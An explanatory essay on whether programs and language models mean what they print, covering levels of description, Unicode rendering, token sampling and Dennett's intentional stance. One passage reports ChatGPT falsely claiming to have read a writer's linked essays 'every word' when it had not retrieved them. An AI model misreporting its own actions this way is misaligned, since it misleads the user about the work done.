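# Can a Program Mean What It Prints? Behaviour, Levels of Description and the Intentional Stance

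## Can a program mean what it prints?

People routinely describe computers as saying things: a bank's website says a payment went through, a station sign says the train is late, a chatbot says Madrid is the capital of Spain. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than half a century over whether such descriptions are literally correct and, if so, what makes them correct. Language models have made the question more pressing because they hold conversations that no programmer wrote in advance. These models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly choosing a next token (a word or part of one).

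A small example illustrates most of the problem. A screen shows the line IT IS RAINING, which any of three programs could have printed.

- The fixed-line program consists of a single instruction, `print("IT IS RAINING")`. It prints the line whenever someone starts it, in a storm or in a drought.
- The sensor program has a wire to a rain sensor on the roof. It prints the line when the sensor is wet and prints nothing when the sensor is dry.
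- The language model prints the line in reply to a typed question, "What is the weather like?" No programmer chose those words for that question.

The screen looks the same in all three cases, dot for dot.

### Five descriptions of one screen

An observer can describe that screen in at least five ways. Each description in the table below assumes that the ones above it are true and adds a further claim. The right-hand column gives a case where the added claim is false even though all the descriptions above it are true.

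| Description | What it claims | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Some dots on the screen glow and others stay dark. | The screen is off. |
| Characters | The glowing dots form the letters I, T, I, S and so on. | A cracked display glows in blotches. |
| A sentence with a meaning in a language | The letters make up an English sentence, which means that it is raining. | A keyboard test fills the screen with random letters. |
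| Something said by someone | Somebody is using the sentence to tell somebody else that it is raining. | A font catalogue shows the line as a sample of type. |
| An expression of the system's own belief | The system that printed the line believes that it is raining, and the line expresses that belief. | A caretaker types the line into a lobby display, which has no view about the weather. |

Disputes about what a program prints begin with the sentence, since nobody disputes that software uses number codes and fonts to turn characters into pixels. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, answering a question with "Madrid is the capital of Spain". They distinguish the string of characters, the English sentence, and anything Claude itself might mean by printing it. Their own claim is only about the sentence.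 They argue that it has its ordinary meaning and is true, and that this is a low standard, which a system can meet without a mind or any intentions.

One of their examples shows how a sentence can keep its meaning when the speaker's purpose fails. A doctor writes a text for a child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse carries out a procedure at four o'clock and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The doctor never meant to instruct the nurse, yet it would be odd to tell the nurse that the words meant nothing.

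Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's output lacks even literal meaning, however useful people find it. Marks have no meaning of their own, they say, and any set of marks can be interpreted in endlessly many ways. Conventions rule out some interpretations, but the speaker's intention has to settle which convention applies on a given occasion. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and only the speaker's intention determines which is meant. On their account, a language model has no such intentions to give its output a literal meaning.

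The line on the screen has a gap of this kind, because it does not specify where it is raining. The engineers who bolted the sensor to a particular roof have filled the gap for the sensor program. Nobody has filled it for the fixed-line program, unless whoever starts the program has a place in mind. The doctor's message counts against the idea that a speaker's purpose must match the meaning the words have for their reader. It does not quite show that words have a meaning when nobody meant anything by them, because a doctor composed that message with something in mind.

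Even if the line is a proper English sentence, whether anyone is saying it is a separate question. The answer depends on speaker meaning (what a person means by uttering a sentence, as distinct from what the sentence means). Form letters and station signs are fairly easy cases. Stone and Stojnić cite philosophers who hold that older text-generating systems can speak as proxies for the people who designed and deployed them. On that view, the building's owner uses the sensor program to tell visitors that it is raining, and the program itself need not believe anything.

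Chatbot errors also show the gap between a meaningful sentence and a belief. Stone and Stojnić discuss an exchange in which a writer, Amanda Guinzburg, asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays she had linked to. ChatGPT replied, "I am actually reading them—every word," although it had not retrieved the essays. Guinzburg could recognise the sentence as false only because it had a meaning. That does not show whether ChatGPT believed it, disbelieved it or had no attitude to it.

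"Does the output have content?" is therefore several questions, and evidence that answers one may not bear on the others. Flawless grammar is evidence that the output is English, but it does little to show that somebody is speaking, and even less to show that the speaker is the machine. Ordinary verbs make it easy to move from one description to another without noticing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) observes that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives ChatGPT the role of an agent before anyone has argued that it is one.

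### Original and derived content

The intentional content of a state or a sign is what it is about, for example that it is raining. "Intentional" is a philosopher's term here and does not mean "on purpose". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that Franz Brentano introduced the idea to modern philosophy in 1874, and that an everyday intention is only one of many states with content, alongside beliefs, hopes and fears. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives everyday examples: a person's name is about that person, a belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary is about South Bend, the blue stripe on a map is about a river, and the needle of a petrol gauge is about the fuel in the tank. A sign can have content even if nothing in the world corresponds to it. The name "Zeus" stands for nobody, but it has content because it purports to stand for someone. Similarly,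 IT IS RAINING keeps its content on a dry day, when it is false.

These examples seem to differ in where their content comes from. The blue stripe is about a river only because mapmakers and map readers use it that way. Philosophers call content derived when it depends on how people use or read the thing that has it. The ink on a shopping list also has derived content. The shopper's belief that there are no eggs at home seems to be about eggs without depending on how anyone uses or reads it. If so, it has original content.

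Any content in the fixed-line program's output seems to be derived from the programmer and from speakers of English. The sensor program is a harder case, because its wire connects it to the weather whether or not anyone looks at the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of such connections. On his account, a state of a device carries information about a property if there is a law-like correlation between them, so that the device would not be in that state unless the property were present. In this sense, the height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about temperature even if nobody reads it.

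If somebody hoses down the roof, the sensor gets wet and the program prints IT IS RAINING. On Dretske's definition, the sensor never carried information about rain, only about water on the sensor, and there was water on it. But the printed line is false, and it can be false only because English speakers gave it the meaning that it is raining. The encyclopedia notes that a theory that explains content by correlation has difficulty explaining how anything could misrepresent, as beliefs and sentences often do. So the wire supplies a kind of aboutness that doesn't depend on readers but is weaker than the kind a belief has.

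It is unclear where even derived content would come from in a language model. Stone and Stojnić point out that in older systems meaning comes from the design, because engineers decide which input data the text must convey and which words convey it. A chatbot generally has no such data to put into words, and no designer picked its expressions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the view that even novel text can inherit its meaning from the text that people originally wrote, though they also raise a difficulty about novel reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names connect to human chains of communication, and looks instead to design intention as a source of meaning and truth.

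The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived content, on the ground that natural selection produced human minds and with them whatever content human thoughts have. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his discussion does not establish that the contents of thoughts are derived. If Dennett is right, "its content is only derived" is no objection to a machine, since the same would be true of people.

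### What counts as behaviour

A program's behaviour is the outputs it gives and those it would give if its inputs were different. It does not include inner workings such as the source code, the wiring or the numbers inside a neural network. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made a similar distinction in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He contrasted behavioural definitions of a mental quality, which refer to what a system actually or potentially does, with structural definitions, which refer to the state the system is in.

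Potential behaviour has to count, because an observer cannot distinguish the three programs by looking at the screen once, but can do so with a few experiments. If an experimenter dries the sensor, the sensor program stops printing, while the fixed-line program prints the same line as before. If the experimenter tells the language model that the sky has cleared and then asks whether to take an umbrella, the reply may well change in a way that neither of the other programs could match. The experimenter can do all this without examining the programs' internal workings, but cannot learn from it how the replies come about. Two programs that gave matching outputs for every possible input would count as behaving alike, whatever went on inside them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, investigate both internal representations and dispositions to act, but only the dispositions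 are behaviour in the present sense.

### Useful, justified, true

Three claims about attributing a belief to a machine are easily confused: that the attribution is useful, because it helps people predict, explain or repair the machine; that it is justified, because the available evidence supports it; and that it is true, because the machine has the belief. One of these claims can be true without another. Navigators find a ship's position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, which is useful but false. An audience may have good reason to think that a speaker believes what he is saying, and be wrong because he is an actor. A sleeping stranger believes that fire is hot, but attributing that belief to her does not help anyone predict what she will do while she sleeps.

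McCarthy was willing to say that even thermostats have beliefs. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or how to repair it. He added that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely.

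That remark fits the three programs well. Saying "the sensor program believes that it is raining" lets us predict nothing that we couldn't already predict from "it prints the line when the sensor is wet". We have no such short rule for the language model. McCarthy noted that even someone with a program's complete listing might find simulating it far too slow to be useful, and might do better by reasoning from the program's beliefs and goals.

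Describing a program as having beliefs can be useful even if the description isn't true. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood*, observes that the only good strategy against a strong chess computer is to treat it as having beliefs about the game and a desire to win, and to work out what a rational player would then do. The computer qualifies as what he calls an Intentional system because this strategy works, not because it "really and truly has beliefs and desires (whatever that would be)". Later writers have found other ways to use this vocabulary without claiming that it is literally true. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk of what chatbots mean as a kind of make-believe. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, credits language models with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they have real beliefs and desires.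 Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test how well an inferred degree of belief predicts a model's answers, but expressly set aside the question of what a belief fundamentally is.

According to interpretationism, having a belief just is behaving in ways that attributing the belief predicts well enough. For an interpretationist, an attribution that predicts behaviour well enough is true, and there is no further fact to discover. Anyone who rejects this view needs an extra premise to get from successful prediction to belief. Two people can therefore accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether the language model believes that it is raining.

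Showing that a program's output has content would not by itself show that the program is conscious. A state's content is what the state is about, whereas a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. *Consciousness and Intentionality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the dispute among philosophers over whether content depends on consciousness or consciousness on content.

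Four views compete over what it takes for a machine to mean something.

- Prediction suffices: a system believes that it is raining if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour well enough.
- Readers supply the meaning: whatever content the line on the screen has, it has because people use it or read it that way.
- The inner process decides: two systems could give the same outputs and yet differ in what they believe, because belief requires the right kind of process inside.
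- Ties to the world are needed: nothing that goes on among symbols can be about rain unless the system stands in a suitable relation to actual rain.

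## From pixels to letters in real software

Engineers know every step by which software turns characters into pixels, whichever of the four views is right. We can therefore use the two lowest descriptions of the screen to see how two descriptions of one machine can both be true, and what evidence is needed to support the higher one.

### One letter's route to the screen

On a Windows computer, the Python instruction `print("A")` sends its letter to the screen by the same route that Sawicki, Jurczyk and Coldwind (2022) traced for a program that prints "Hello World".

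The A starts out as a character code, the number that stands for a character inside a computer. The code for the Latin capital A is 65. Most software takes its codes from Unicode, a standard that the Unicode Consortium created to replace many hundreds of conflicting ways to encode characters. In Unicode this code is written U+0041, because 65 is 41 in base sixteen. Software must then store the number as bytes (groups of eight binary digits). The UTF-8 encoding uses one byte for an A, 01000001, while UTF-16 uses two.

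Python translates the instruction into six simpler ones, one of which calls the function that prints. That function sends the A through three components. The first turns the character into bytes, the second collects bytes in an output buffer (a waiting area in memory), and the third handles output to the console, the window in which text programs print. Text can wait in a buffer until a line ends or more than 8,192 bytes have accumulated.

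The Python program cannot draw in the console itself, so it makes a system call (a request to the operating system). Windows then passes the text to a separate program that manages the console. That program stores the A in a grid of rows and columns. Another part of the program reads the grid the next time it redraws the window.

To draw a character, the software looks up its code in the console's font, usually Consolas, and finds a glyph, the shape that the font gives to that character. The glyph is stored as an outline, a set of points joined by straight lines and curves. Small programs inside the font, called hints, adjust the outline so that it lines up with the pixel grid at small sizes. The software then rasterises the outline, converting it into a bitmap, a grid of coloured dots. It keeps the bitmap and reuses it the next time it needs an A of that size.

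Finally, Windows combines the console with the other open windows. It treats each window as a picture pasted on a rectangle, and the graphics chip works out the colour of every pixel on the screen. The chip writes these colours to the frame buffer, a region of memory with an entry for each pixel. A screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, at four bytes a pixel, needs about 33 million bytes. The graphics chip sends the whole picture to the monitor, typically sixty times a second.

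Each stage has its own operations and its own ways of going wrong.

| Stage | What it works on | Operations | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Strings of characters | Join, compare, capitalise | The programmer typed B instead of A. |
| Encoding | Codes and bytes | Encode, decode | Software decodes the bytes by the wrong table, and é turns into Ã©. |
| Output buffer | Waiting bytes | Add, empty | The program crashes first, and its last line never appears. |
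| System call | Requests to the operating system | Open, write, close | Windows refuses the request because the console has closed. |
| Console | Rows and columns of text | Scroll, wrap, select, copy | A long line breaks in the wrong place. |
| Font | Codes and glyphs | Look up a shape | The font has no shape for the code, and an empty box appears. |
| Rasteriser | Outlines and bitmaps | Scale, hint, fill | One leg of the A comes out thicker than the other. |
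| Window manager | Pictures of windows | Stack, blend | Another window covers the A. |
| Frame buffer and screen | Colour values and dots | Write, refresh | One dot stays red whatever its entry in memory. |

A technician who sees an empty box in place of a letter looks at the font, since a new monitor would show the same box. Checking the pixels would not reveal that the box is a fault, because the screen displays exactly the colours in the frame buffer.

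### Machines built on machines

Computer scientists have long thought of such arrangements as machines built on other machines. Dijkstra (1971), in *A Short Introduction to the Art of Programming*, starts with a hardware machine A, which engineers can build but programmers find cumbersome, and an imaginary machine B, which programmers would love to use but engineers cannot build. Someone then writes a program that makes A behave like B. Programmers can then write for B and forget about A. Python is an example of B, and so is the console, which accepts the instruction to write a character although no chip in the computer has such an operation. Each of these stacked machines is a layer, which offers operations to the layer above and is built from operations of the layer below.

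One of Dijkstra's examples is the instruction `x := (a + b)*(c + d)`. At one level, it is a single action. On a machine that can hold only one running result, it takes seven steps: fetch a, add b, put the sum aside, fetch c, add d, multiply by the first sum, and store the answer as x. If the programmer replaces the multiplication with a division, only the sixth step changes. The machine carries out the instruction by taking the seven steps, so it would be odd to say that it really took the steps but did not really carry out the instruction.

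What a number stands for depends on what the machine does with it. Dijkstra explains that a computer keeps its data and its program in the same store, both as numbers. The byte 01000001 stands for sixty-five when the machine adds it to something, and for the letter A when the machine looks it up in a font.

### How a language model's letters get there

A language model's letters reach the screen by the same route, but a different process selects them. Software splits the conversation so far into tokens and replaces each token with its number on a fixed list, the vocabulary. The network takes in this sequence of numbers and computes a score for every token on the list. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

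$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that it comes next. $T$ is the temperature, and lowering it makes the tokens with the highest scores more likely.

Suppose the reply so far is IT IS, and the vocabulary has only three tokens (a real one has many thousands): RAINING with a score of 3, SUNNY with 2 and TUESDAY with −1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. At 0.5, the first two are about 88 and 12 per cent, and TUESDAY's is close to zero. Separate software then samples, drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the sequence, and the network computes new scores. The loop continues until the software draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Other software converts the token numbers into characters, which then go through encoding, buffers,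 fonts and pixels like any others.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2024) distinguishes a strict and a loose sense of "language model". In the strict sense, a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. It doesn't choose a token or print anything. In the loose sense, the term covers the larger system, including the software that samples and prints. The model that answered the question about the weather is a language model in the loose sense.

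Tokens cause errors that programs working on character codes do not make. Language models became known for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, trace the mistake to how the word enters the network. It may arrive as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network receives three numbers and no letters. They compare this to a limit of perception and think it is weak evidence about whether the model can reason. A one-line Python program counts the r's correctly because it works on characters, but people don't take this as evidence that it reasons better.

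### Three letters that look alike

A line of text can look correct and still contain the wrong letters. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic alphabets each have a capital letter shaped like an A, and many fonts draw all three with the same pixels, but Unicode gives each a different code.

| Letter | Code | Bytes in UTF-8, in base sixteen | Small letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin A | U+0041 (65) | 41 | a |
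| Greek Alpha | U+0391 (913) | CE 91 | α |
| Cyrillic A | U+0410 (1040) | D0 90 | а |

The last column shows one practical reason for the separate codes. *Unicode's characters* explains that software can convert a capital Alpha or a capital A to a small letter and automatically get the one that looks right. If the two capitals shared a code, the software would have to infer the alphabet from the surrounding text. There is also a historical reason. The Unicode Consortium notes that earlier character sets, including Japanese ones, already kept the three alphabets apart, and that merging them would have caused insurmountable problems with existing data.

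If someone types the first letter of APPLE on a Russian keyboard, a search for the English word misses it, even though the word looks the same. Fraudsters exploit this when they register web addresses that look like a bank's.

Conversely, one code can produce many shapes. A Latin A can be upright or slanted, thick or thin, plain or ornate, and its code is still 65. The Unicode Consortium prints a preferred glyph for each character in its charts, but accepts that other forms may be correct in other circumstances. So neither the pixels nor the character determines the other.

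People decided where to draw the boundaries between characters, and they did not draw them the same way everywhere. Latin, Greek and Cyrillic text share a single code for the full stop. Chinese and Japanese share codes for thousands of characters that differ only slightly in typeface. People also dispute whether "letter" is a reader's category. But once the standard exists, whether a machine treats the first letter of APPLE as Latin or Cyrillic is a fact about the machine that anyone can check with a search.

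### A program that prints a picture

A program can display an A without ever handling a character code, by copying a stored picture of the letter into a window. An ordinary program that prints U+0041 can produce exactly the same pixels.

An observer can tell the ordinary program from the one that shows a picture of an A in a minute by their behaviour, without looking at their source code. If she changes the font, the ordinary program's A changes shape but the picture doesn't. If she searches both windows for the letter A, she finds it only in the ordinary program's window. If she copies the contents of each window into an email, the ordinary program's A arrives as a letter she can edit, while the other window yields a picture or nothing.

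The ordinary program's A may well come from a stored picture, just as the picture program's does. As Sawicki and colleagues describe, font software keeps and reuses the bitmaps it has made, and in early computers a font was simply a set of stored pictures, one for each character and size. The programs differ in how the picture is selected. The ordinary program selects it using a character code, a font and a size, so changing the code from 65 to 66 produces a B. The picture program has no number that anyone could change to get a B.

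Many phones can now copy text out of a photograph, but they need another program to examine the shapes, guess which letters they are and assign the codes. Given a lone A, that program has to guess whether it is Latin, Greek or Cyrillic, because the dots are the same for all three.

Both programs fit the description "it lights these pixels", but only the ordinary one fits "it prints letters". The second description helps us predict what a search will find, what will arrive in the email, and what the line will look like in another font. In one experiment, Sawicki and colleagues wrote a few lines of code that intercept whatever a Python program prints and convert it to capitals, so that "all caps everywhere" came out as "ALL CAPS EVERYWHERE". The code works for any text in any font. To get the same effect by rearranging pixels, a programmer would first have to write software that recognises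 letters.

None of this makes the letter something that exists in addition to the physical machine. A complete description of every transistor would determine what happens when the observer changes the font, though working this out would take an enormous calculation. A list of lit pixels would not, because it covers only the last step of the process.

### What makes a layer real

Describing a program's output as letters lets people correctly predict what will happen with inputs that nobody has tried yet. People also describe machines in ways that nobody takes seriously, as when an office worker says that the printer is sulking. An apology or some time alone might help if the printer really were sulking, but nobody expects either to work, and the description adds nothing to "it has stopped printing".

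Describing a program by the letters it prints also works across different kinds of hardware. Dijkstra recalls that programs in the machine code of one computer were useless on any other, and became obsolete when an institute replaced its equipment. A program that prints an A now runs unchanged on laptops and phones whose processors have different instructions. It even works with a braille display, which forms letters by raising small pins, so "it prints an A" is still true there even though no pixels light up. The picture program is useless on such a display.

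The same holds for layers inside a program. In *Virtual machines and program comprehension*, Tenenberg discusses a search program that relies on a stack, a pile of items from which the program always takes the top one. A reader can follow the search without knowing how the stack works. Tenenberg wrote the stack in software, but says he could in principle have built it in hardware. A programmer can also write the lower parts without knowing what anyone will use them for. The people who wrote the Windows font software, for example, did not need to know anything about rain. Similarly, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms*, software conforms to an algorithm if it gets the same results, whatever procedure it follows.

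Errors provide another kind of evidence. The Cyrillic A in APPLE is the wrong letter, even though the machine's pixels, memory and processor are all working perfectly. When a stuck pixel leaves a red dot in the middle of a Latin A, the display is faulty but the letter is right and will copy correctly. Nothing counts as a mistake in purely physical terms, because a burnt-out transistor obeys the laws of nature just as well as a working one. Calling something an error requires a standard, and people have written one down for letters. The font and the search software were built to follow that standard, so departures from it have regular effects that an engineer can trace.

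### "It only switches pixels"

A Python program that prints an A also switches pixels, so "It only switches pixels" is a bad objection to the claim that it printed an A. People who doubt that a machine means anything often object in the same way, by saying that it only does something simpler. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) collect such remarks about chatbots, including "autocomplete on steroids", and call the reasoning behind them the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, they say, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player.

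A more careful sceptic would add the premise that the simpler description explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this for language models, and they offer a dilemma. If "everything" includes understanding questions and answering them, the sceptic has admitted that the model does these things. If it does not, the sceptic has assumed the point in dispute. But a sceptic can avoid this dilemma by describing what needs explaining in neutral terms, as the strings that the model prints in response to other strings. She can then argue that next-token prediction accounts for all of these strings and leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. This argument does not assume its conclusion, so it needs a different answer.

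In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a lower-level explanation makes a higher-level one redundant only if the two compete and the lower one is better. It isn't obvious that they compete, since most people accept both that a woman reached for a glass because she was thirsty and that her nerve cells made her arm move. Nor is the lower-level explanation always better. "It predicts the next token" fits anything a model might print, sensible or absurd, so it doesn't help anyone forecast the output. The claim that a model can keep track of other people's false beliefs is riskier, because the model should then pass further tests of that ability, and it may fail them.

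Their complaint applies to the slogan, not the full calculation. Anyone with all the numbers inside the network can compute the exact probability of every next token, but only by repeating the network's own calculation separately for each network and prompt.

Saying that a model predicts tokens is already a fairly high-level description. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) asks why the sceptic does not go lower and say that the model only multiplies numbers. If she thinks that would leave something out, she needs a reason to stop at tokens rather than go higher. The paper imagines two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first answers well about pitchers and badly about whisking eggs. The paper takes Shanahan as an example of the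 view it attacks, but Shanahan says he never meant his "just" as reductionism. He now wishes he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think the right description of a thing depends partly on what people have developed it to do. They argue that Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner, became a toy because the manufacturer reworked it for play, for instance by adding colours. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but it remains a water displacer because its makers designed it for that purpose and do not seem to have reworked the basic product since. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

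This is a reasonable account of what a product is for but a poor guide to what a system can do. A designer could spend years making the stored picture of an A more legible, and a text search would still not find it. Likewise, training a model until its answers satisfy people may make answering questions its function without settling whether the model believes its answers.

People also confuse how a system came about with what it does now. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of a monk who swears an oath of celibacy, using a brain that evolution shaped to promote reproduction. No one would describe his oath as an attempt to reproduce. Similarly, the fact that developers trained a model to predict tokens is part of its history, and we can't infer from it whether the model has learned anything else.

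Answering the "only" argument therefore does no more than remove an objection. A hundred-dollar bill, another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, can be valuable although it consists of linen and cotton, but a forgery can be made of the same materials. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, produced its replies by simple rules, and some users felt that it understood them. The rules alone did not show that those users were wrong, but longer conversations did. Cappelen and Dever accept that ELIZA had no mind, and mention a company vice-president who did not know he was typing to a machine. After four sentences from ELIZA, he replied "this is ridiculous" and asked to talk in person.

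Cappelen and Dever believe that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans, but they need a separate argument to show it. They begin with what they regard as a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then argue that whatever reliably answers questions knows things, that whatever knows things believes them, and so on through intentions and goals. The argument depends mostly on the opening observation, which sceptics deny. *Deflating Deflationism* concludes more modestly that some models may have beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense of those words. It also accepts that a lower-level explanation is sometimes better. For example, models train on countless human descriptions of conscious experience, which may be enough to explain why they produce such descriptions themselves.

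Letters were an easy case because engineers built that layer on purpose and published its rules. If a language model has a layer of beliefs, it arose in training rather than by design, so researchers have to find it without a specification to check it against. They would need to show that attributing beliefs to a model predicts what it does in untested situations, that the same attributions work for networks built differently, and that some of the model's errors can be explained only by attributing a false belief to it.

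## Dennett's intentional stance

People have no specification for one another's beliefs, yet they routinely predict what others will do by working out what they think and want. A driver who assumes that the cyclist ahead has seen the red light and doesn't want to be hit expects him to stop. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) bases a theory of belief on the success of this method. He argues that a system is a believer in the full sense of the word if the method reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. If he is right, an observer can justify even the last of the five descriptions of the screen from the machine's behaviour, without looking inside it.

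### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player can adopt any of three stances, which are strategies for prediction.

| Stance | What she relies on | How she predicts the move | What can upset the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The machine's physical make-up and the laws of physics | She traces the electrical energy through every circuit until the reply appears. | Only a mistake about the machine's physical state or the laws |
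| Design | The assumption that the machine works as designed | She follows the program's instructions one by one. | A broken part |
| Intentional | The assumption that the machine is a rational agent with beliefs and desires | She looks for the best move available to a player who knows the position and wants to win. | A broken part or a badly written program |

The physical stance works for everything in principle, and it is the only one we can use to predict a breakdown, such as a computer failing to start because it is full of flood water. Using it to predict an ordinary chess move would mean tracking far too many variables. The design stance ignores materials and assumes that a thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, it no longer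 behaves as designed, and we can predict what it will do only from the physical stance.

By 1971, Dennett thought, the best chess computers were too complex for even their own designers to predict by following the program. An opponent could still ask what a good player would do in the machine's place. Suppose she moves her knight to a square where the computer's rook could take it, but where her bishop could then take the rook. The steps that Dennett lists in *True Believers* go like this:

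1. She decides to treat the computer as a rational agent.
2. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. It ought to know where every piece stands, how each one moves, and that taking the knight would cost it the rook.
3. She works out what it ought to want. It ought to want checkmate and, as a means to that, to avoid giving up a rook for a less valuable knight.
4. She predicts that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes. It will leave the knight alone.

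Taking the intentional stance towards a chess computer leaves a player with far fewer moves to prepare for, though it doesn't tell her which one the computer will make. Of the many legal moves in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen have any merit. She may also need to attribute ignorance or error to the computer, or ask whether it has information about her own weaknesses, such as her inability to see four moves ahead. For Dennett, the computer has this information only if it guides the computer's moves, so storing it is not enough. A sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses the information in it only in a useless sense.

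Outside chess, an observer needs rules for attributing beliefs and desires. The main rule in *True Believers* is to attribute belief in all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A drinker who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the barstool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake. The observer starts with the desires that anyone ought to have, such as those for survival, food and comfort. She also starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and lowers her estimate as it makes mistakes.

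Words let us attribute desires in much finer detail. Nobody could work out that a silent diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But words can also make a desire look more exact than it was. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "How many?" The customer would have to give a number, although he never had one in mind. The same caution applies to a language model, since it does nearly everything in words. If it puts the chance of rain at 73 per cent, the figure alone is not evidence that it has an equally exact belief.

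None of this would count for much if the method did not predict behaviour. Dennett points out that astrologers also have a popular strategy for predicting what people do, with detailed rules, and that we could call people "astrological systems" if it worked. As far as anyone knows, there are no such systems. So he needs a way to distinguish real patterns from ones that observers read into things.

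### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) approaches the question through something much simpler than a mind. He prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made them all. It alternated ten black dots with ten white dots along each row, which gives five black squares with gaps between them, and added random noise, more to some frames than to others. The squares are almost perfect at 1 per cent noise, but at 50 per cent the frame is indistinguishable from random dots.

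Suppose someone has to send one of these frames down a wire. She can always send the bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. For the cleanest frame, she can use fewer bits by sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88..." Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the bit map. He proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

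He does not work out the lengths, and listing the exceptions one by one turns out to help only with the cleanest frame. It takes 10 bits to pick out one dot among 900, so a frame with 90 wrong dots needs 900 bits for the exceptions alone. Information theory gives a better figure. If each dot has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the shortest possible code for the errors has an average length of about

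$$900 \times \left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right] \text{ bits.}$$

| Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits to list them one by one | Bits in the shortest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% (two frames) | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Describing the black squares adds a little to each total. At 33 per cent noise, the squares still pass the test if describing them takes fewer than 77 bits. At 50 per cent, the description is no shorter than the bitmap. So a pattern can be real even when a third of the dots depart from it, and the table shows how much the departures lengthen the description.

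Often an observer does not need the exact dots. The description "black squares with 25 per cent noise" is very short and fits two of the frames equally well. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do much more calculation. Both can get rich from their bets. Scientists make similar choices when they use Newton's mechanics for everyday engineering, although Einstein's is more accurate.

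*Real Patterns* then discusses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game has a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time advances in ticks. At each tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule carefully is taking the physical stance, and can predict the whole grid perfectly because nothing is hidden or uncertain.

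People who watch the game soon start to talk about objects larger than single cells. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal after four ticks. An eater is a shape that can destroy a glider in four ticks and repair itself. Although no cell ever moves, someone who adopts the design stance can quickly predict that a glider will reach an eater. The prediction is usually correct, but it can fail if stray debris gets in the way.

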